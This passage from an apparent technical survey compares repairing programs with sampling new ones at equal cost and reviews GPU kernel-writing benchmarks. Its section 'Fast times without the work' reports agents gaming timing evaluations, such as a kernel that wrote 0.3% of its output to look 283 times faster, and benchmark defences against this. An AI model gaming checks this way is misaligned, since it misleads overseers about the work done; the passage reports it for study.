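Teams also usually need more turns. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams took 3.8 times as many turns as single agents. At that rate, the four agents would take 76 turns and read about 1.75 million tokens, even if each kept a separate history. Prompt caching would reduce the price, but agents with different instructions at the start of their prompts couldn't share a cached history.

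*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in web development as the number of agents grew. Use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which the paper treats as the efficient size, but total use kept rising. The total matters more to someone paying the bill, and a low average per agent doesn't mean the extra agents were worth their cost.

The evidence for independent checking is better. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numerical answers are easier to verify. Independent teams, which had no such check, made 4.6% more errors. But fewer factual errors did not always mean more completed tasks, and a single agent could make a separate checking call without the rest of the team.

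A checking agent is useful only if its checks are thorough. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, including AG2, a separately developed version of AutoGen. They grouped 14 kinds of failure into specification problems, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The verifying agents often made only superficial checks. Clearer role prompts and different communication patterns helped somewhat but did not make the systems reliable. Misalignment between agents occurs only in teams, but the other failures are not all evidence against using teams, because a single agent can also misread a task or skip a check.

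### AutoGen at Microsoft

Microsoft has stopped adding features to AutoGen. According to the notice in Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository, the framework is in maintenance mode, its community now manages it, and new users should start with Microsoft Agent Framework. Atlan's *What Is AutoGen?* dates the change to 2 October 2025 and reports that two of AutoGen's original creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, run AG2.

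Microsoft describes Agent Framework as the direct successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, its other toolkit for building agents. Microsoft wanted to combine AutoGen's experimental ways of coordinating agents with Semantic Kernel's stability. The framework reached release-candidate status in February 2026 (Microsoft, 2026) and is now available for production use. Besides agents, it offers workflows, in which developers lay out the steps as a graph, save progress at checkpoints and decide where a person should step in.

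## Repairing a program compared with writing a new one at equal cost

When a program fails its tests, an agent can repair it or sample a new one. Repair is worthwhile only if it succeeds more often than sampling new programs at the same total cost. Many papers instead compare repair with a single attempt, which is much easier to beat.

### When a repair breaks even

Suppose there are 100 easy tasks, which a fresh sample solves 80% of the time, and 100 hard tasks, which it solves 10% of the time. The agent can't tell them apart. After one sample per task, 20 easy tasks and 90 hard ones remain unsolved. Hard tasks make up half of all tasks but 82% of the failed ones, so a failure suggests that the task is hard.

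Two more fresh samples would solve 96% of the remaining easy tasks and 19% of the remaining hard ones, or about 36 of the 110 failures (33%). If a repair costs as much as two fresh samples, it has to succeed more than 33% of the time to be the better choice. If it costs only as much as one, it has to succeed more than 23% of the time.

An agent that ignored what a failure reveals about the task would greatly overestimate the benefit of sampling again. From the average success rate of 45% per sample, it would calculate a 1 − 0.55², or 70%, chance that at least one of two samples succeeds. It would then reject many worthwhile repairs.

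More generally, let p be the chance that a fresh sample solves a particular task, and let a repair cost as much as m fresh samples. After f failures, the repair must succeed with a probability above

1 − E[(1−p)^(f+m)] / E[(1−p)^f]

where E is the average over all tasks. With the same numbers and m = 2, the bar falls to 23% after two failures and 20% after three. But a lower bar doesn't necessarily favour repair, because hard tasks are usually hard to repair as well. In the example, a repair method that fixed all 20 easy failures would still have to fix at least 17 of the 90 hard ones.

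### Repair trees and sample budgets

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with sampling new ones at equal budgets. It tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 Python problems from APPS, of which 60 were introductory, 180 were job-interview level and 60 were from competitions.

The method builds a repair tree. The model writes d first drafts, and a script runs each one on the tests. If none passes, the model receives each failed draft with its error message and writes r repairs for it, each preceded by a short explanation of the fault. The full tree contains d + d·r programs, so the fair baseline is pass@k with k = d + d·r. Both repair and independent sampling could use all the benchmark's tests to recognise a correct program.

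Olausson and colleagues generated one large tree per task, with 50 drafts and up to 25 repairs for each failed draft. For each combination of d and r, they drew 1,000 smaller trees at random from the large one, because generating new trees for every combination would have taken a lot of compute.

With GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many tasks as 20 fresh samples, while two drafts with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh samples. Both setups generated about the same number of programs, so whether repair helped depended on how the agent divided its budget between drafts and repairs.

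On APPS, repair beat fresh sampling by up to 8% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gained slightly with the largest numbers of drafts, while Code Llama mostly matched or trailed fresh sampling. On HumanEval, the largest gains were 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5, which already solved nearly every problem without repair. These percentages are relative, so an 8% gain on a 50% baseline would be four percentage points.

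Counting programs leaves out the tokens used for explanations, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison counting every token the model generated. The main trends held. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked through the tree one program at a time and stopped at the first success. Neither budget includes input tokens. The input to a repair call contains the failed program and the error as well as the task, so repair would compare less favourably on actual price.

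Repairs succeeded less often on harder problems. GPT-4's repair success rate was 28.8% on introductory problems, 8.7% on interview problems and 8.6% on competition problems. Fresh samples also succeed less often on harder problems, so difficulty alone doesn't determine which method is better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained more from repair as problems got harder, while Code Llama gained less.

### Why varied first drafts help

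Some failed drafts need one small correction, and others use an approach that can't work. Suppose 30% of failed drafts are repairable, and each attempt to repair one of these succeeds half the time. Attempting one repair on each of ten failed drafts then has an 80% chance of producing at least one correct program. Attempting up to ten repairs on each of two failed drafts has a 51% chance, because 49% of the time neither draft is repairable.

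In another experiment by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote 80 explanations of failed programs, and then 25 repairs from each explanation. The results were similarly split. For 41 explanations, none of the repairs worked, and for 23 others, at least 23 of the 25 worked. Generating more repairs from the same program and explanation therefore added little. In the repair trees, each repair had its own explanation, so the repairs probably varied more.

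Models also tend to stay close to a program they have just seen. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* measured this with small Qwen2.5-Coder models. It compared fresh samples, ordinary repair with test results, and a placebo control, each with up to eight retries. In the control, the model saw its failed program and a notice that it was wrong, but no test results.

| MBPP+ tasks solved (%) | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
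|---|---|---|---|
| First program only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh samples | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |

For the smallest model, repair with test results seems to score 12.2 points higher than a single program, but it scores 6.1 points lower than fresh samples. The test results added no statistically significant benefit over the notice at any model size.

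When the prompt included a model's failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh samples. Adding two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt had no significant effect, so prompt length doesn't explain the harm from including the failed program.

Staying close to a draft hurts more when the draft is poor. A DeepSeek model that solved 20.1% of tasks on its first attempt scored 13.8 points lower when given the failed program and notice than when drawing fresh samples. The 7B Qwen model, which started at 70.9%, lost only 1.9 points. Better drafts may be why the problem seems less serious for stronger models, but the study tested none larger than 7B.

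### Feedback quality as the bottleneck

Even with a test result, a model may explain the failure incorrectly. One APPS task asks for the winner of an election, meaning the candidate with more votes than any other. In the example, the leading candidate has 4 of 11 votes. The faulty program requires more than half the votes, so it announces a runoff. GPT-4's explanation was that the program should also accept exactly half. That change would leave the answer wrong, because the task doesn't require a majority.

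To test whether such explanations were limiting repair, Olausson and colleagues had a stronger model write them. The weaker model still wrote the drafts and repairs.

| Repairs that passed all tests (%) | Own explanations | GPT-3.5's explanations | GPT-4's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, HumanEval | 9.1 | 20.1 | 39.3 |
| Code Llama, APPS | 1.1 | 2.2 | – |
| GPT-3.5, APPS | 4.7 | – | 11.5 |

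With a stronger critic, repair beat both fresh sampling and the model's own repair at every budget. This is good evidence that poor explanations limited the weaker models, but weaker evidence that using a critic saves money, because a GPT-4 call cost far more than a call to either of the other models. At equal dollar cost, GPT-4 might do better by writing the program itself.

Sixteen people, 15 of them graduate students, served as the stronger critics for GPT-4. They explained the faults in 40 failed programs, with two people working on each program. They could see the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations, and could run the code or search online. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation.

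| GPT-4 repairs that passed all tests (%) | GPT-4's explanations | People's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. People also suggested large changes somewhat more often, and in seven cases they said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. For 16 of the 40 programs, all 50 repairs based on GPT-4's own explanations failed. Human explanations led to at least one correct repair for seven of those 16.

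Human help was expensive, at about $3 per explanation (participants received $15 for about five). The study didn't record how long each explanation took, and its sample favoured easy problems, with only three interview tasks and three competition tasks.

The quality of feedback still matters for newer models. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested thirteen open-weight models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. A student model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a teacher model commented after each failure. On Codeforces programming problems, students solved an average of 52.8% when they retried without comments, 57.0% with their own comments and 68.7% with comments from the best teacher for each student.

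The last figure is somewhat inflated because Cupiał and colleagues chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results. The comparison also gives every method the same number of attempts but doesn't count the teacher's calls. Students that retried without comments could still see their earlier attempts, so this baseline may be weaker than fresh sampling.

A good explanation helps only if the model can act on it. In these experiments, the gains depended more on which model received the explanations (the student) than on which model wrote them (the teacher). GPT-OSS-120B did better than Gemma 4 31B on the first attempt on three of the four benchmarks, but Gemma generally improved more and finished ahead. A model's score without feedback is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it will gain from repair.

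### Simple retries priced in dollars

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran several coding agents on HumanEval, including Reflexion, LDB and LATS, and recorded their costs. Reflexion has the model write down lessons from failed attempts and use them when it retries. LDB records a program's intermediate variable values and asks the model to check the code block by block. LATS searches a tree of alternative programs and reflects on failures.

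They compared these agents with three simple baselines. Each baseline runs the example tests from the task description and submits the first program that passes. The benchmark's separate evaluation tests then determine the score.

- Retry sends the same prompt up to five times at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses, but hosted models can give different answers even at zero.
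- Retry with rising temperature, which the paper calls warming, uses zero for the first attempt, 0.3 for the next two and 0.5 for the last two.
- Escalation starts with the small Llama 3 8B and moves on to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and finally GPT-4, stopping when a program passes.

None of the baselines shows the model its failed program or the test results. They use execution to decide when to stop, so any gain comes from trying again.

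| HumanEval, averages of five runs | Tasks solved (%) | Cost of all 164 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one program | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Retry with rising temperature, GPT-4 | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3 | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0 | $134.50 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 |

Retrying with a rising temperature did as well as LDB for less than half the price. Both solved about six more tasks than writing one program. The additional tasks cost 9 cents each with retrying ($0.52 in total) and 73 cents each with LDB. LATS cost 55 times as much as retrying with a rising temperature and solved fewer tasks.

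Retries added few model calls partly because HumanEval was easy for GPT-4. Most first programs passed the example tests, so few tasks needed a retry. On a benchmark where most first programs fail, allowing up to five attempts could take nearly five times as many calls as allowing one.

The comparison is less fair to Reflexion and LATS, which relied on tests they wrote themselves, while the baselines and LDB used the given tests. False alarms from the self-written tests may have made Reflexion and LATS lose some correct programs, and both scored below a single GPT-4 program. LDB is the cleaner comparison because it had the same kind of tests as the simple retries, and its extra debugging calls brought almost no improvement.

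Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Retrying with a rising temperature solved 90.6% of the problems for $3.88, and LDB solved 91.2% for $9.31. Escalation solved 87.6% for $0.42, which was slightly more than GPT-4 solved with one program per problem, at a seventh of the price.

These scores and prices are out of date. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and HumanEval leaves newer models little room to improve. The baselines are still worth running on harder tasks because they show how much of an agent's gain comes from trying again.

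### Selecting and repairing in theory

When no tests are provided, a script can select among fresh samples by running every program on every set of tests the model wrote. It then chooses based on how many tests each program passes, how many other programs behave like it, or a combination of the two.

Menet and colleagues analyse two ways of measuring agreement between programs. All-or-nothing counting treats two programs as the same only if all their test results match, while partial credit uses the share of results that match. Suppose two programs match on 90% of possible tests, and the model writes ten tests. The probability that the programs match on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the all-or-nothing result depends heavily on which tests the model happened to write. The share of matching results usually stays near 0.9.

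The signal-to-noise ratio, an estimate's squared average divided by its variance, measures reliability. In this example, it is 90 for partial credit and about 0.54 for all-or-nothing counting, so partial credit's ratio is 168 times as high. With m independent sets of tests, partial credit provably has a ratio at least m² times as high.

The gains in practice are much smaller. On Qiskit, the quantum-computing benchmark, Qwen3-235B solved 61.4% of tasks when the script gave credit only for sets of tests that a program passed completely. Giving partial credit for individual tests raised this to 63.2%. For CodeT, a method that combines agreement between programs with passed tests, partial credit raised the score from 59.0% to 62.2%.

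For repair, Menet and colleagues use Thompson sampling, a strategy that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. They argue that a language model can approximate this strategy because its training data include histories of failed attempts followed by working code. A repair prompt contains the same kind of history, so the model's next program is like a random draw from possible programs, weighted by how likely each is to be correct given the failed attempts.

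This analysis leads to the bound in the first section. Neither repair nor fresh samples can settle what the task description leaves open, but varied samples can cover several interpretations of it, and tests supplied with the task may then identify the right one.

An agent can also use both methods by repairing for ten rounds and then selecting from all ten programs. With self-written tests, this gave Qwen3 the scores in the last row below, under two results from the first section:

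| Tasks solved (%) | LeetCode | Qiskit | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last program after ten rounds of repair | 72.1 | 56.2 | 33.1 |
| Best of ten independent programs | 25.1 | 63.2 | 35.4 |
| Best of the ten programs from repair | 73.4 | 60.8 | 36.2 |

Selecting among the attempts gave better results than taking the last repair in all three cases, so an agent shouldn't assume that its latest program is its best. On Qiskit, ten independent programs still provided better candidates to select from than repeated repair did.

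Selecting a program needs no further model calls if the tests already exist, but running every program on every set of tests takes time. Ten programs and ten sets of tests require 100 test runs per task. In one Qiskit experiment, generating the programs and tests through repair took 12 hours and 42 minutes, and running all the combinations took another 21 hours and 32 minutes. In a large codebase with slow tests, these runs could cost more than the model calls.

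Both methods also depend on the model's ability to write tests. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote invalid tests, and gained little from selection and nothing from repair with its own tests.

### Equal-budget tests on newer models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared a repair loop of up to five attempts with five fresh samples per task on HumanEval. Repair solved more tasks with two of the four models and used fewer tokens with all four. However, the repair loop stopped when a program passed, while fresh sampling always drew five. The last column below gives an estimated upper limit on the tokens fresh sampling would have used if it had also stopped at the first success.

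| Model | Repair: solved (%) | Repair: tokens | Five samples: solved (%) | Five samples: tokens | Samples with early stopping: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 195,000 | 79.9 | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 112,000 | 90.9 | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 155,000 | 86.0 | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 102,000 | 92.7 | 223,000 | 66,000 |

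For example, Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 of the 164 tasks with its first program. Drawing up to four more samples for each of the other 28 would take at most 276 samples in total, instead of 820. This estimate assumes that the first fresh sample passes as often as the first program in the repair run, although the two runs used different temperatures. If sampling stopped once a program passed, it would use fewer tokens than repair for all four models.

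The differences in accuracy are also small. Repair leads by four tasks with Llama 3.3 70B, but that model's first-attempt score varied by five tasks between sessions. This evidence suggests that repair and fresh sampling perform similarly for these models, though fresh sampling is probably better for the smallest one.

The type of error may help predict whether repair will work. Across Arimbur's seven models, repair eventually fixed about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error shows almost exactly what to change. A wrong answer may mean that the whole approach is wrong, in which case writing a new program could be the better choice.

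*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared fresh samples with SWE-agent, a coding agent that can run and debug code in a terminal, on harder problems. It used 216 Codeforces problems published after the release of the models it tested, which included OpenAI's o3. Fresh samples solved more problems than the agent at every budget up to the limit of $2 per problem, and they also did better when the methods were compared by number of model calls. Splitting the budget among three shorter agent runs didn't close the gap.

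Dong and Shigida counted a problem as solved if the official Codeforces judge accepted any of the samples. This gave fresh sampling an advantage, because a user without access to the judge would have to choose which sample to submit. The result therefore applies best where reliable tests exist and checking another program takes little time or compute.

They also derive a rule for comparing methods. If one run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

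−ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose a fresh sample costs $0.05 and succeeds 10% of the time, while an agent run costs $0.50 and succeeds 50% of the time. Ten samples cost the same as one agent run and have a 65% chance of including a correct program, so sampling is more likely to succeed for the same money.

The formula assumes that repeated runs are independent and that p stays the same. Averaging p over easy and hard tasks would overstate the value of further samples, as in the break-even example, so the formula works best when applied separately to tasks of similar difficulty.

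Repair also depends on how detailed the feedback is. Some LiveCodeBench tests are hidden, so a failure shows only that something is wrong. If there are 1,000 equally likely one-line fixes, testing one yields only 0.011 bits of information on average, because it will almost certainly fail and rule out just that fix. Adnan and Kuhn tried repair with recorded variable values on the LiveCodeBench tasks that ordinary repair had failed to solve. Up to five rounds of it solved 11 tasks, the same number as the single fresh program that began each run. They recommend generating new programs instead of repairing when the failing test is hidden or the task is a competition problem.

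On BigCodeBench, where the failing inputs were visible, the advantage of repair over fresh samples grew with model size. Among the tasks that ordinary repair had failed to solve, six fresh samples solved 26% for the 7B model and 16% for the 72B model, while a new repair loop with recorded variable values solved 29% and 27%. The larger model had fewer tasks left, but they were harder. It also tended to write the same wrong program again, so further samples helped less.

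## GPU kernels: repair guided by compilers, tests and timing

Current models can find most one-line faults by reading a short program, but they are much worse at predicting from the code how fast a program will run on a particular chip. Programmers of graphics processing units (GPUs) usually measure the speed instead. If execution feedback can offer something that fresh samples can't, the benefit should appear in GPU kernel repair.

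### What a kernel is and how researchers score it

A GPU does thousands of small calculations at once. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU to carry out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Most people who build AI models use the kernels that come with the PyTorch software library, many of which experts have already tuned. A new kernel is worth having only if it gives the same results in less time, so researchers measure both correctness and speed.

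*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal. The PyTorch code builds the whole diagonal matrix and mostly multiplies by zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a kernel that instead multiplies each row by a single number, and it ran 13 times as fast. Another common technique is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel so that their intermediate results stay in the GPU's small, fast memory instead of passing through its large, slow one.

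KernelBench has 250 tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. The model reads the PyTorch code and writes a replacement. A script compares the two outputs on five random inputs and averages the running time over 100 runs. The score is

fastₚ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[kernel i is correct and its speedup exceeds p]

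where N is the number of tasks and the speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's. So fast₀ is the share of tasks with a correct kernel at any speed, and fast₁ is the share with a correct kernel that beats PyTorch.

### Ten samples against ten rounds

Ouyang and colleagues allowed repeated sampling and iterative refinement ten calls each per task, and counted the best kernel each method produced. They ran refinement three times. In the first run, the model saw only its previous kernel. In the second, it also saw compiler errors, the result of the correctness check and, for correct kernels, the running time. In the third, it also saw output from a profiler, which breaks down the running time by operation.

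| fast₁ (%) | One kernel | Ten samples | Refinement: previous kernel only | Plus errors, checks and time | Plus profiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Level 1: DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| Level 1: DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | – | 18 | 41 | 43 |
| Level 2: Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Level 2: DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Level 2: DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | – | 44 | 62 | 72 |
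| Level 3: Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Level 3: DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 22 | 14 |
| Level 3: DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | – | 4 | 12 | 18 |

The paper reports that refinement beat sampling in five of six comparisons, but this count uses the best of the three refinement runs in each comparison. If either of the last two columns is chosen in advance and used for all six, refinement wins four, ties one and loses one.

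Refinement lost to sampling only with DeepSeek-V3 on Level 2, where sampling scored 14%. Refinement produced correct kernels on at most 9% of those tasks, so it would have lost even if all of them had been fast. The settings also gave sampling more variety, because refinement always used temperature zero while DeepSeek-V3's samples used 1.6. With 100 samples, DeepSeek-V3's Level 2 score rose to 37%. But on Level 1, 100 samples produced no correct kernel for any of 34 convolution tasks.

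DeepSeek-R1 gained the most from refinement, but the researchers had no sampling baseline for it because the provider's interface didn't let them set a temperature. On Level 2, nine extra calls on each of 100 tasks produced 36 more fast kernels, or one for every 25 extra calls. Taking ten samples per task might also have produced some of those kernels.

### What each kind of feedback adds

Averaged over the nine rows, refinement that also used errors, checks and running times scored 7.6 points higher than refinement that used only the previous kernel. Adding the profiler raised the average by another 1.3 points. The profiler helped DeepSeek-R1 at every level, but on Level 3 it lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by eight points and Llama's by six.

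Much of the first gain came from producing working kernels for more tasks. On Level 1, DeepSeek-R1 produced a correct kernel for 72% of tasks without feedback and 95% with it. If the same proportion of correct kernels had been fast, fast₁ would have risen from 18% to only 24%, but it rose to 41%. The running times in the feedback probably explain some of the remaining increase. The model may also have produced more working kernels per task, making a fast one more likely.

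On Level 3, the profiler raised the number of tasks with a fast kernel from six to nine of 50, while the number with a correct kernel fell from 25 to 21. These are small numbers from single runs.

### Two kernels over ten rounds

The next table follows DeepSeek-R1 on two tasks. The model had no profiler on the first, a Level 2 sequence that starts with a 3D convolution, but had one on the second, a 2D convolution from Level 1.

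| Round | 3D convolution sequence | 2D convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong result | 9.1 ms |
| 2 | Wrong result | Compile error |
| 3 | 11.4 ms | 1.57 ms |
| 4 | 1.36 ms | Compile error |
| 5 | Compile error | 1.83 ms |
| 6 | Compile error | 1.43 ms |
| 7 | 1.39 ms | Compile error |
| 8 | 1.33 ms | 1.13 ms |
| 9 | Compile error | Compile error |
| 10 | Wrong result | 1.46 ms |
| PyTorch | 1.29 ms | 0.47 ms |

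In the first task, the model tried CUB, a library of ready-made GPU routines, called its functions incorrectly and then corrected the calls. In the second, the model achieved the big improvement by round 3 by computing the output channels in parallel instead of one after another. Most later attempts to speed up the kernel initially broke it.

Both kernels were at their best in round 8 and worse in round 10, so a script has to keep the fastest correct version. Neither beat PyTorch, so both count as failures under fast₁, even though each sped up eightfold. On a third task, another 3D convolution, all ten kernels compiled but gave wrong values. As in ordinary bug fixing, wrong results were harder to repair than compiler errors.

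### Refinement and sampling with newer models

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4LLM*, repeated the ten-call comparison on Level 2 with three newer models.

| Level 2 tasks (%) | Correct: samples | Correct: refinement | Faster than PyTorch: samples | Faster than PyTorch: refinement | Over twice as fast: samples | Over twice as fast: refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 100 | 63 | 64 | 8 | 4 |
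| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 69 | 62 | 9 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 87 | 100 | 76 | 70 | 30 | 25 |

Refinement now produces a correct kernel every time, but sampling finds more of the very fast ones. On a task that multiplies matrices, adds a bias and applies ReLU, GPT-5.4's best sample fused all three steps into one kernel and took 1.39 ms. The refined version left the multiplication to PyTorch, fused only the last two steps and took 8.11 ms, slightly slower than PyTorch alone. Once the model had a working kernel, it made only small changes to it. On another task, refinement corrected a wrong result and produced a kernel that took 6.02 ms, while the best sample took 8.12 ms.

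*KernelBenchX* (2026) also found that refinement mostly makes local fixes, which produce more working kernels, though the added ones tend to be weak. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with a feedback loop beating sampling at the same budget. But an improvement from any round of the loop could count, whereas the samples had to be combined into a single kernel. The paper also found that feedback made the output less stable when the model was poor at the target language.

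Zeng and colleagues address this by restarting the search from time to time with a short summary of what worked and what failed, much as Reflexion does. With 15 attempts per task, restarts raised the share of tasks with a kernel faster than PyTorch from 90% to 95% for GPT-5.4, from 93% to 99% for Claude and from 94% to 97% for GLM-5.

I am cautious about the size of these speedups. In the ReLU example, fusing the last two steps saved nothing, so nearly all of the sampled kernel's gain must have come from faster multiplication, probably in lower-precision arithmetic. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) let the PyTorch baseline use TF32, a less precise number format that GPUs multiply faster, and checked correctness more strictly. With these changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, and none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average at any level.

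### What current agents achieve and what they cost

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed cost figures, in *Omokage*. They had 28 models convert 30 ordinary C programs into GPU code, with no limit on spending. They compared each result's running time with a hardware bound, the least time the chip would need for the original algorithm given the chip's peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. An agent can beat this bound by using a better algorithm, by computing at lower precision and then restoring the lost accuracy, or by keeping data on the chip between steps.

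Gemini 4 Neon's correct programs averaged 2.0 times the speed of the bound, and each program cost about $14 and took 1.3 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.6 times and took 3.6 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 cost about four times as much as Neon and was slower on average than Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cost half as much as Fable. OpenAI's models took 6 to 23 minutes per program but reached only 7–41% of the bound. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached 32%. Each model tried each program once, so individual results could easily change.

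Other 2026 systems use their calls for a wider search or for training. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, 2026) allowed 50 rounds per kernel and beat PyTorch on 14 kernels from four AI models, with speedups of up to 2.83 times. *CUDA Agent* (2026) trained a model on compiler, test and profiler feedback. The model's kernels beat torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, on every task in Levels 1 and 2 and on 92% of tasks in Level 3.

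A faster kernel may save little time overall. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that two groups of expertly tuned kernels account for 80–86% of the running time of transformers, the networks behind language models. That leaves a realistic overall gain of about 1% for transformers, compared with a projected 8.6% for recommendation systems.

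### When agents can choose to use a profiler

Agents in the main *Omokage* experiment could time their programs but not profile them. Seven models then repeated all 30 tasks with access to NVIDIA's profilers. In 63 cases, the agent used a profiler and both the original and repeated runs produced correct programs. The program from the repeated run was more than 10% faster in 23 of these cases and more than 10% slower in 22. Opus 5.5 used a profiler every time, and nine of its programs were faster and nine were slower.

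The profiler does not explain all the speedups in the repeat run. GPT-6.1 Sol did not use the available profiler on 29 programs, and 18 of them still became faster, so a second attempt or the changed prompt was enough to improve those. Sessions that used a profiler tended to cost more, though this may be because agents used it on the harder programs.

Profiler output may be more useful when the model is weaker or the measurements are chosen carefully. Tsou and Wu (2026), in *Correct First, Fast Second*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 KernelBench tasks. Putting profiler output in the prompt gave the best overall result, 43% correct, but only a multi-agent loop solved any Level 2 tasks (three of ten). *Less is more* (2026) reports better kernels when a system learns which profiler measurements to show than when it always shows the same ones.

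### Fast times without the work

An agent trying to reduce running time may do so without performing the required computation. One of Agarwal and colleagues' kernels appeared to be 283 times as fast as PyTorch but wrote only 0.3% of its output. In *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) flagged 14.5% of their own agent's submissions for gaming the evaluation. They now run each kernel in a separate process, lock the chip's clock speed, clear its cache and scan the code for known tricks. They also removed tasks with loopholes in their descriptions.

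Badly chosen inputs can create shortcuts too. One *Omokage* task was to find the shortest routes through a network, but the random distances included so many zeros that every answer was zero. Programs from four models exploited this and ran 24 to 78 times as fast as the bound. After Zhang and colleagues switched to measured internet delays, no program beat the bound. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* likewise changed the benchmark's problem sizes and widened its random tests.

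A kernel can also be slow in use even when its speed in the test is real and not the result of cheating. Zeng and colleagues describe a convolution kernel that was faster on its own but slowed down the full network, where the previous layer had already left the data in fast memory. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) therefore times kernels inside the complete software to catch such slowdowns, and keeps the timer in a separate process to guard against tampering.

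### How timing differs from a failed test

Running times let the model compare two working versions of a kernel and build on the faster one, which pass-or-fail results don't allow. But there is no pass mark for speed, so the agent has no clear point at which to stop. An AI judge reviewed the 840 *Omokage* sessions and found only six in which the agent had a good reason to stop when it did.

A kernel's speed is hard to predict because it depends on the chip. DeepSeek-R1's first attempts ran faster than PyTorch on 36% of Level 2 tasks with one NVIDIA GPU and 47% with another. Describing the chip in the prompt made little difference for Llama or DeepSeek-V3. It led DeepSeek-R1 to try specialised matrix instructions on about half of the matrix multiplication tasks, but most of those kernels failed to compile.

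The measurements also take little time. A hundred runs of a 1 ms kernel take a tenth of a second, plus compilation. The PyTorch code provides the right answers, so the model doesn't have to write tests that may be wrong. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026), however, ran over a thousand agents at once and found that the rate of reliable timings, rather than the number of agents, limited the search. It produced correct kernels for all 235 SOL-ExecBench problems.

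A hardware fault in the *Omokage* study showed how agents perform without this feedback. One GPU failed, and 27 sessions ran entirely without a working one before anyone noticed. The agents checked their code on a CPU instead, and 23 of the 27 programs were correct. Losing the GPU hurt speed more than correctness, at least for the stronger models. Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol submitted nine correct programs in total, and none beat the bound. Sol's version of one grid calculation reached 77% of the bound, compared with 173% when the GPU worked. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 mostly called NVIDIA's own tuned library, and 10 of their 13 correct programs ran within 10% of the speed they reached with a GPU.

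## RLEF: training a model to use execution feedback

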